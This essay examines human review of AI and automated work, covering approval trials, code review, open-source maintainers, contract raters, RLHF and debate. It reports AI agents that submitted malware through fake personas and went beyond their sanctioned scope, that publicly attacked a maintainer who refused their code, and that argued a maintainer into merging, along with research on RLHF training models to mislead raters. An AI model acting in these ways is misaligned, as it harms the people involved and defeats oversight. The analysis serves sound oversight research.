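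The choice of testers matters most here, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. M in the reviewer's threshold was therefore close to zero. F, the loss from a needless stop, was probably small too, but someone paid to finish a coding session has some reason to keep going. A developer who might lose a week of her own work has much more reason to check. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

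The trial had no comparison group with more authority, expertise or stake in the outcome, so it can't show whether the testers missed the command because of their low status, because they were tired or because one-line commands are hard for anyone to judge. The testers could reject any command, so a lack of authority to do so can't explain the result.

A better trial could randomly assign developers to review commands on their own project or an unfamiliar one, recruit both junior and senior developers, and vary when the dangerous command appears. With about 200 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 25%. Anthropic's trial had enough testers for five groups of that size.

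Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the trial's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. If they switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if manual review were the better check.

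Some Anthropic customers who generally like auto mode still check some work themselves, according to interviews in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of it and checks each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Kai Zhou, who works for the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own coding but reviews comments on colleagues' work before they go out.

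Anthropic similarly still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In its earlier post, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. This advice is compatible with the trial if a senior engineer examining three important commands reviews them differently from a tester clicking through 50. The trial and the customers' accounts make this plausible, but nobody in either case measured what share of dangerous commands such an engineer catches.

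### Reviewing the finished code

A developer normally submits finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can examine before it is merged into the main project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and AI had written about 90% of them.

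The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers did at least as much work as before. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the extra approvals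 must have left less time for each.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Developers who submitted AI-written changes also did not submit more bug fixes than new features in the following two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and suggests that the company could do without some of its earlier human review. Automated reviewers may have caught many of the errors, or human reviewers may not have been catching many before.

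But a revert rate, like an override rate, counts only errors that someone notices, and fewer people were looking for them. Developers may also repair a fault without undoing the original change. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

The decline in human attention extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell both for changes written with AI and for other changes. Reviewers may have less attention left for their colleagues' code because agents produce so much of it.

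### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

An obvious remedy for weak review is to assign it to senior staff. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done so after a series of outages on its shopping website. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. A briefing note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards among the factors contributing to the outages.

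Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread widely.

Internal documents complicate that account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one. CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Controlled friction could mean something other than a senior's approval, so the note doesn't prove that the reported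 rule existed. After a separate incident in its cloud business, Amazon did confirm that it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

If Amazon did adopt the rule, no published figures show whether it worked. A senior engineer would probably recognise more errors than a junior one, and could reject a junior's change without risking her own job. But the junior might check the agent's work less carefully, knowing that someone else would look at it. The rule would also have done little to prevent the incident Amazon describes if the senior engineer had trusted the same outdated wiki.

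Senior engineers can also develop approval fatigue. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do it well at first but soon do it poorly. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, notes that Amazon sells AI services and gains if customers drop human checks. However, Anthropic's trial is consistent with Brandwine's claim. At the output recorded by He et al., a senior engineer responsible for five juniors would have more than 220 pull requests a month to approve, or about ten a working day, on top of her own work.

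## Volunteer maintainers who refused an AI agent's code

Engineers at a company like Amazon review code as part of a paid job, and can ask a manager for help when the queue grows too long. Many people who maintain open-source software do similar work unpaid, in their spare time. Anyone can read open-source code, copy it and propose changes to it, and many companies build products on it.

Strangers propose changes as pull requests, and a change enters the official version only when a maintainer merges it. This makes the maintainer a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense. Maintainers also usually know the code better than almost anyone else, but many have little status despite this authority and expertise. They have no employer to back their decisions, they argue with contributors in public, and nobody can discipline the strangers who pressure them.

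### A warning from a passing student

In July 2026, an AI agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, was taking part in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well several advanced models could attack a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet. This case was the most serious, but AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

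The maintainer had help from a member of the public, whom Reuters (2026) identified as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. Demir had no role in the project. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for software to work on that would improve his CV. He posted a warning that the change hid malware. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied that nothing was wrong. Demir thought they belonged to people, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly.

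Two people carried out the check. Demir noticed the danger and objected, but could not stop the change. The maintainer, who could, took a stranger's warning seriously. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have found the malware alone.

Demir had reason to keep quiet. The argument took place on GitHub, where he had come as part of his job search. Some employers judge applicants by their activity on the site, so a false accusation could have hurt his chances. Nobody had asked him to check the code, so nobody would have blamed him for saying nothing. With F high and M close to zero, the threshold formula predicts that he would speak only if he was nearly certain, unless he cared about harm to the software's users.

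Testing the code made him more certain. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran it in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it. Unlike the AI that many of the laboratory volunteers followed, the chatbot was right. Running the code gave him evidence that didn't depend on anyone's word, but it was risky. A diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), shows that the agent briefly had access to the environment he used. If he had run the code on his ordinary computer, he could have become a victim of the attack he was investigating.

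In the hospital studies, colleagues seemed to help nurses resist a bad order, but Demir's apparent colleagues made him doubt a correct judgement. Suppose he was 90% sure that the code was malicious, and an independent reviewer then called it safe. If such reviewers clear 20% of malicious code and 95% of harmless code, his confidence should have dropped to 65%. But an account run by the code's own author would call it safe either way, so its opinion should have left him at 90%. Demir had no quick way to tell whether an account was independent.

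AISI writes that some of the agents' attempts nearly succeeded, and that the defence depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A maintainer's refusal also blocks only that one change, and the agent can try again elsewhere. After the public challenge, this agent considered continuing under a new identity. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and ended all the runs within an hour, which neither Demir nor the maintainer could have done.

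AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, so it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, contrasts the incident with a separate Anthropic test in which no person had to approve the agent's software before others could install it. That software ran on 15 real systems. One case of each kind is weak evidence, but requiring approval at least gives a person the chance to check the software before others install it.

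### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. In response, the maintainers began requiring that any new code come with a human who could show that they understood it. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the software faster, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

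The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It had looked up his past contributions and personal information, and it accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition. Some details in the post were invented. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online.

The rule allowed Shambaugh to refuse the code without finding a fault in it. The checklist at Johns Hopkins helped nurses in the same way, by giving them something easy to check. Such a rule also excludes good code, and critics asked why he hadn't merged a useful improvement. Shambaugh answered that the maintainers had reserved the task for a beginner to learn from. He had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have refused the change anyway. His refusal was reasonable,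 but it doesn't show whether he would have caught dangerous code.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

An attack like this can follow a correct refusal as easily as a mistaken one, so it adds to T, the personal harm from any objection, right or wrong, in the formula for naviHealth's case managers, (F + T) / (F + M). If F is 1, M is 9 and T is 0, a maintainer refuses any change with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If one refusal in 50 brings an attack that does him 100 units of harm, T averages 2 and his threshold rises to 30%. If colleagues or an employer absorbed most of that harm and left him with only 20 units, the threshold would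 be 14%.

Shambaugh did not give way, but he had unusual advantages. He knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessive person might come after him. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. He also had considerable standing as one of a team of maintainers on a famous project.

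The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. They had set it up with OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer, and mostly supervised it with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually told it to answer them without asking. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down." The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

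If the operator's account is true, the operator also failed as a human check before the attack reached Shambaugh. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but wasn't reading what it wrote, and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

### An objection that didn't last

A maintainer of Anaconda, the installer for Fedora Linux, did give way. On 27 May 2026, Williamson (2026) complained on Fedora's mailing lists that an account apparently run by an AI agent had submitted incorrect fixes and answered objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". According to It's FOSS, the Anaconda team reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a new version. The account's owner said that someone had compromised the account.

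The maintainer had the authority to refuse the change and objected to it, but it still went in. Williamson interprets the maintainer as "overwhelmed", but the explanations may simply have convinced the maintainer, in which case the failure was one of judgement. If Williamson is right, the maintainer still believed the objection but got tired of defending it.

The catch-rate formula treats objecting as a single event, but in a public argument the reviewer may have to object again after every reply. The table shows the probability that a reviewer is still refusing after several replies, assuming the chance of refusing again is the same each time.

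| Chance of holding firm after each reply | After 5 replies | After 10 replies | After 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Real people may become more stubborn or tire as an argument goes on, so the chance probably isn't constant. But an agent can easily produce twenty replies in minutes, while a volunteer has to read each one. This differs from approval fatigue because the reviewer may be alert and still want the argument to end. A maintainer can avoid this by closing the discussion after the second reply, but has to be willing to look rude to someone who may be an honest contributor.

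### XZ Utils

People can wear down a maintainer too. Lasse Collin was the longtime maintainer of XZ Utils, a small compression program that many Linux systems rely on. Schneier calls him "the lone unpaid engineer in charge" in *XZ Utils Backdoor*. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to open-source projects and soon became a regular contributor to XZ.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* records the growing pressure on Collin. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Collin had not yet accepted one of Tan's changes. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was still maintaining a related program. Collin apologised for his slowness, wrote that his resources were "too limited", and suggested that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar complained again eight days later. Neither critic had appeared on the mailing list before, and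 they may have been working with Tan.

Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, a developer who did not work on XZ, discovered it the following month.

The backdoor could get in without Collin's approval. When every change needs a reviewer's approval, a reviewer who does nothing still keeps bad changes out. The emails complaining about delay targeted that protection, and they seem to have helped persuade Collin to share his authority. His expertise could then no longer protect the program from changes that didn't need his approval. Most people would advise an overworked volunteer to appoint a second maintainer.

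The emails may not have been decisive. Collin had accepted four of Tan's changes before the first complaint, and he badly needed help. A newcomer who did good work for two years might have won his trust without any pressure.

A maintainer with expertise and the authority to stop a change can refuse it, and that was enough for Shambaugh and for the maintainer whom Demir warned. But neither provides anyone to share the work, answer critics or vouch for a newcomer. The nurses at Johns Hopkins could page a senior physician when a doctor wouldn't listen, while Collin had nobody equivalent to turn to. Still, the four cases differ in too many other ways to show that standing explains their different outcomes. For example, Collin faced a campaign lasting years, while Shambaugh dealt with an agent that openly identified itself as one.

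### Refusals that become news

Successful attacks often stay hidden, so public reports can make maintainers look better at stopping them than they are. Suppose maintainers face 100 harmful changes and refuse 50. If ten of the refusals become public but only one of the acceptances does, because nobody has noticed the other 49, maintainers will seem to have stopped ten of 11 harmful changes, or 91%, rather than half.

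The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because maintainers turn down poor code every day without anyone writing about it. Shambaugh's refusal became news because the agent retaliated, and XZ did because the backdoor was so dangerous.

Maintainers may not know they have dealt with an agent. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes one that opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers merged several of them without realising that an AI had written them. The code met their standards, so merging it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a rule like matplotlib's can't keep out an agent that maintainers don't recognise.

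AISI's incident is less exposed to this bias than the others because the institute had records of its agents' actions and could have found an accepted change as well as a refused one. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Still, one refusal in one attempt is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

Seeded errors would give a better estimate, but sending them to unsuspecting volunteers would waste their time. A project's maintainers could agree to receive a few faulty changes at unannounced times, with one colleague ready to block any they accepted. The testers would also need to argue back when a maintainer refused, because a test that ended at the first objection would have counted the Anaconda case as a success.

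## Contract raters who judge answers beyond their expertise

Companies pay people to rate a chatbot's answers as good or bad, and a developer combines each person's ratings with thousands of others to train or test the model. Unlike volunteers who maintain open-source software, who can reject a change, these raters can't block a change to the model. If enough raters approve wrong answers, the model can learn to give more wrong answers.

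### From ratings to a trained model

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People rate a set of answers, often by choosing the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The language model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use a reward model because paying people to score every answer written during training would cost too much.

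Individual raters' careless mistakes do little harm because they will probably cancel out, but errors that raters share won't. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, a reward model that predicts raters well will learn that preference and score the wrong answer higher.

Training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. In the standard mathematical treatment, developers choose a number β that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Fully optimised training multiplies the model's original odds of giving each answer by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, their odds are 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.1 and the model originally gave both answers equally often, the new odds are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give the wrong answer 98% of the time. Real training usually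 stops well before this point, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

### Google's contract raters

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on new instructions for contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old instructions told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or maths. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. One contractor had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone ...".

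Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, which a historian can do for a medical answer. It added that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. If so, a rater's error would mislead Google about Gemini's quality without training Gemini to repeat it. However, GlobalLogic's raters did more than give scores. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that one of them, Ricardo Levario, often rewrote answers and drafted instructions that Google used in training.

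Ratings from non-experts can outweigh those from experts. Suppose ten raters receive a legal question. Two are lawyers, who each have a 90% chance of preferring the right answer. The other eight each have only a 40% chance, because the wrong answer sounds better. If only the lawyers rate the question, 90% of the ratings favour the right answer on average. If all ten rate it, only 50% do, so the combined ratings no longer show which answer is right. The raters' notes could prevent this, but only if Google gives less weight to ratings with notes.

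Raters had little standing either. Fraizer reports that generalists at GlobalLogic earned at least $16 an hour, and "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned at least $20. The company kept Levario, a former teacher, on temporary status for a year without paid time off. It laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, and some found out when their logins stopped working. Goreja, citing WIRED, reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs later that year. Many also worked fast. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that contractors at two other firms reviewed Google's chatbot at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour.

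GlobalLogic fired Levario and another rater, Michael Bailey, while they were organising a union. It declined to comment to Fraizer. In a statement quoted by HR Grapevine (2025), Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

These dismissals followed disputes over pay and conditions, so they don't show that anyone lost a job for rating an answer too harshly. But some of the company's rules could affect the ratings. Fraizer reports that content moderators had to be 97% accurate and could not ask each other too many questions. The limit on questions makes it harder to get a colleague's second opinion, which may have helped the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment. An accuracy target can also penalise a rater who alone spots a mistake, if the company measures accuracy by agreement with other raters.

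### Specialists who write the criteria

By 2026, AI companies were paying large numbers of professionals to define what a good answer is. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough. Programming was an exception because a computer can run code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies began paying specialists to write detailed grading criteria.

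One of these specialists, a writer who uses the pseudonym Katya, found work through Mercor. The company says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Katya and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers to them, and lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the work.

Such a list works like the nurses' checklist at Johns Hopkins. If a lawyer writes that a good answer must mention a two-year deadline, a person or program with no legal training can check for it. But the list covers only the mistakes its writer foresaw. A model trained on it could learn to mention the deadline and still give bad advice.

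Katya had more relevant expertise than many of Google's generalists, but her position was no more secure. Nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Like most of the workers in the article, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. Similarly, in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) describes workers at Uber's AI-training business who reported higher hourly pay than in similar jobs but also chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals.

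Pay varies widely, even for specialists. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical advertised rates for law, medicine and finance as $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. Higher pay may attract people who know the subject, but it can also make them more anxious to keep the work.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program to solve a problem. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge work the models produced before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgements.

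| Task | Time allowed | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. Across the three versions, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers overall, although the answers were barely more often correct. Laziness doesn't explain this, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

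Training had made the models better at passing hurried checks. Evaluators usually tested a program with a few simple inputs, so the researchers had rewarded the model for passing each program's two simplest tests. The model learned to write tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. In the reading task, the model backed wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves.

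Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples they checked lacked the information needed to answer, and it gave the reward model no passage at all. With neither model able to identify the right answer, training could reward little except a convincing argument.

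Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with general chatbot ratings and repeated the training. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They had also switched to a newer language model. When they put the old faults back, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repair the other two versions or repeat the test with human evaluators. They found a milder fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

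Wen's figures still show that people rejected fewer of that particular model's errors, but they are no longer good evidence that well-run RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. The faulty experiment is perhaps most informative about raters who can't check what they are rating, because a rater without the expertise, like a reward model without the passage, can judge only how convincing an answer sounds.

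### Two models arguing before a judge

Developers can't make every rater an expert in the subjects they judge, so researchers have looked for ways to help less expert judges. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The format gives each model an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. It relies on the truth being easier to defend than a lie against an equally capable opponent.

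*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. The debaters argued over three rounds, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

Human judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and to 88% with a debate. The adviser had the same quotation tool as the debaters, so the extra ten points probably came from having an opponent. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate.

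Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. The accounts clerk faces the same problem with her supplier records. One model might argue that the roofer and the scaffolder are duplicates, and another might reply that their bank details differ. If she can open both records, the debate has shown her where to look. Otherwise, she has to choose between two confident claims that she can't verify.

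The judges also had much more time than many contract raters. They spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of more than nine minutes each.

Later studies covered harder subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed disputed factual claims, and every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while language models that imitated particular kinds of people reached up to 78.5%.

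Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the participants in each experiment to start with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters had no verified quotations. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

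The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is poor for a choice between two statements. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% for their accuracy, so they may have done no better than chance. The group with a single adviser also started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve. Comparing this study with Khan's suggests that verified evidence matters a great deal, though the questions, judges and debaters also differed.

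Carro and colleagues got more accurate judgments by combining several people's votes. Groups whose members voted independently after reading a debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy. Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after it read the debates.

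In both experiments, judges were more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues dropped judgements made with less than 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94%, and 65% of the questions remained. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. This supports GlobalLogic's old rule of letting raters skip questions, since they can skip the ones they are unsure about, but the rule works only if someone more capable answers those questions.

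### Evidence in place of a verdict

Ordinary raters can sometimes judge questions that are difficult for an AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker correctly classified 87.7% of them as accurate or inaccurate, while individual human raters, recruited online without special fact-checking skills, correctly classified 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several raters.

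Jain and colleagues then gave new groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on those uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from websites | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

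Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it also led raters to repeat the AI's mistakes, and overall they did not do significantly better than with no help. A rater who followed every verdict would have been right on only 60.5% of these sentences, worse than if they had ignored the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

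Accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and groups of raters who had evidence decided the other 280. That would cut errors from about 236 to 167, with people checking only one sentence in seven.

Jain's experiment also included a form of debate, in which raters saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". It neither helped nor harmed them, and they may have ignored it. Unlike Khan's debaters, each side had only one turn and could not answer the other. The raters could also look things up online, so the debate had less to add.

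AI can also help raters by writing critiques that point out possible flaws in an answer. Jain and colleagues cite research on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built to find mistakes in code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A critique can direct a rater to a line of code she can test herself, but if she can't test it, she is still deferring to a machine when she accepts the critique.

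Raters may also need different help as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, through practice or perhaps because weaker raters had left. Showing them evidence no longer improved their judgements of the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those judgements less accurate than giving no help. A company that tested its raters' software once and kept it for a year could end up making its best raters less accurate.

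## What the cases share, where they differ and the conditions they support

Google's contract raters could not block an answer and, in many subjects, could not tell whether it was right. The nurses whom Rank and Jacobson telephoned could judge the order they were given and refuse it. The table compares these and other reviewers step by step. Where nobody measured whether a reviewer could object safely or had enough time, the entry is a judgement based on the circumstances.

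| Reviewer | Could notice the error | Could judge it | Could stop the action | Could object safely | Had time | What happened, and where the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses telephoned by "Dr Smith" | About half did | They trusted the doctor's dose | Yes | Doubtful | Ten minutes | 21 of 22 started to comply. About half didn't notice, and the rest didn't object |
| Nurses told to give too much Valium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | 16 of 18 refused |
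| United 173's junior crew | Yes | Partly | Only through the captain | Required to speak, but wary | At first | The plane crashed. They hinted, and the captain didn't act |
| Students told to cut too soon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depended on the surgeon | Yes | 82% or 30% spoke up. The others didn't object |
| Nurses with the catheter checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | They stepped in during 12 of 38 procedures |
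| Staff who warned about dofetilide | Yes | Yes | No | They did object | Yes | The cardiologist overruled them |
| Students with a faulty flight aid | The gauges showed it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | They followed 65% of wrong instructions, by not looking or not believing the gauges |
| naviHealth's case managers | Often | Often | No | No | Heavy caseloads | Most requests for longer stays failed, by their account. Some gained no hearing, and others had reason not to ask |
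| Polish job-centre clerks | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | With a written reason | Unclear | They changed under 4% of profiles. Nobody knows how many were wrong |
| Cigna's doctors | Not without opening the file | Yes, if they looked | Yes | Probably | About a second | They reportedly signed 300,000 refusals in two months without looking |
| Uber's reviewers in Kraków | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Uber couldn't prove to a court that the check was real |
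| Testers shown a dangerous command | It was on the screen | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Yes | They blocked 13.6%. The rest didn't notice or didn't understand |
| The maintainer whom Demir warned | With help | With help | Yes | In public | Yes | The maintainer refused the malware |
| Anaconda's maintainer | Yes | At first | Yes | In public | Yes | The maintainer objected, then gave way |
| Google's contract raters | In part | Often not | No | Insecure jobs | Often little | Their catch rate is unknown |

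Reviewers under pressure from a senior colleague or a manager's target had usually seen the problem, and the check failed because they kept quiet, only hinted or were refused. When reviewers could freely reject a machine's work, the check usually failed earlier, because they didn't look or didn't recognise what they saw. The nurses who took Dr Smith's call failed in both ways, and the Anaconda maintainer apparently spotted the fault but then gave way to a machine's arguments.

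The cases can't show how common each failure is. Researchers designed some of them to produce errors, and others became public because something went badly wrong.

### Low status or too much work

The experiment in which a surgeon followed two scripts provides the cleanest evidence that status matters. Only the surgeon's manner differed between the two groups of students, so volume and fatigue can't explain why one group spoke up far more often.

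High status doesn't guarantee a good check, however. Cigna's doctors had high status, and so do judges, whose standing frees them to object but doesn't make their objections right. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews evidence on American judges who see a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant poses. These judges often overrule recommendations to release people before trial, which leaves more people in jail. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge may have good reasons to depart from a score, since the software leaves out much of what the law requires a judge to weigh, but those reasons don't easily explain the racial gap.

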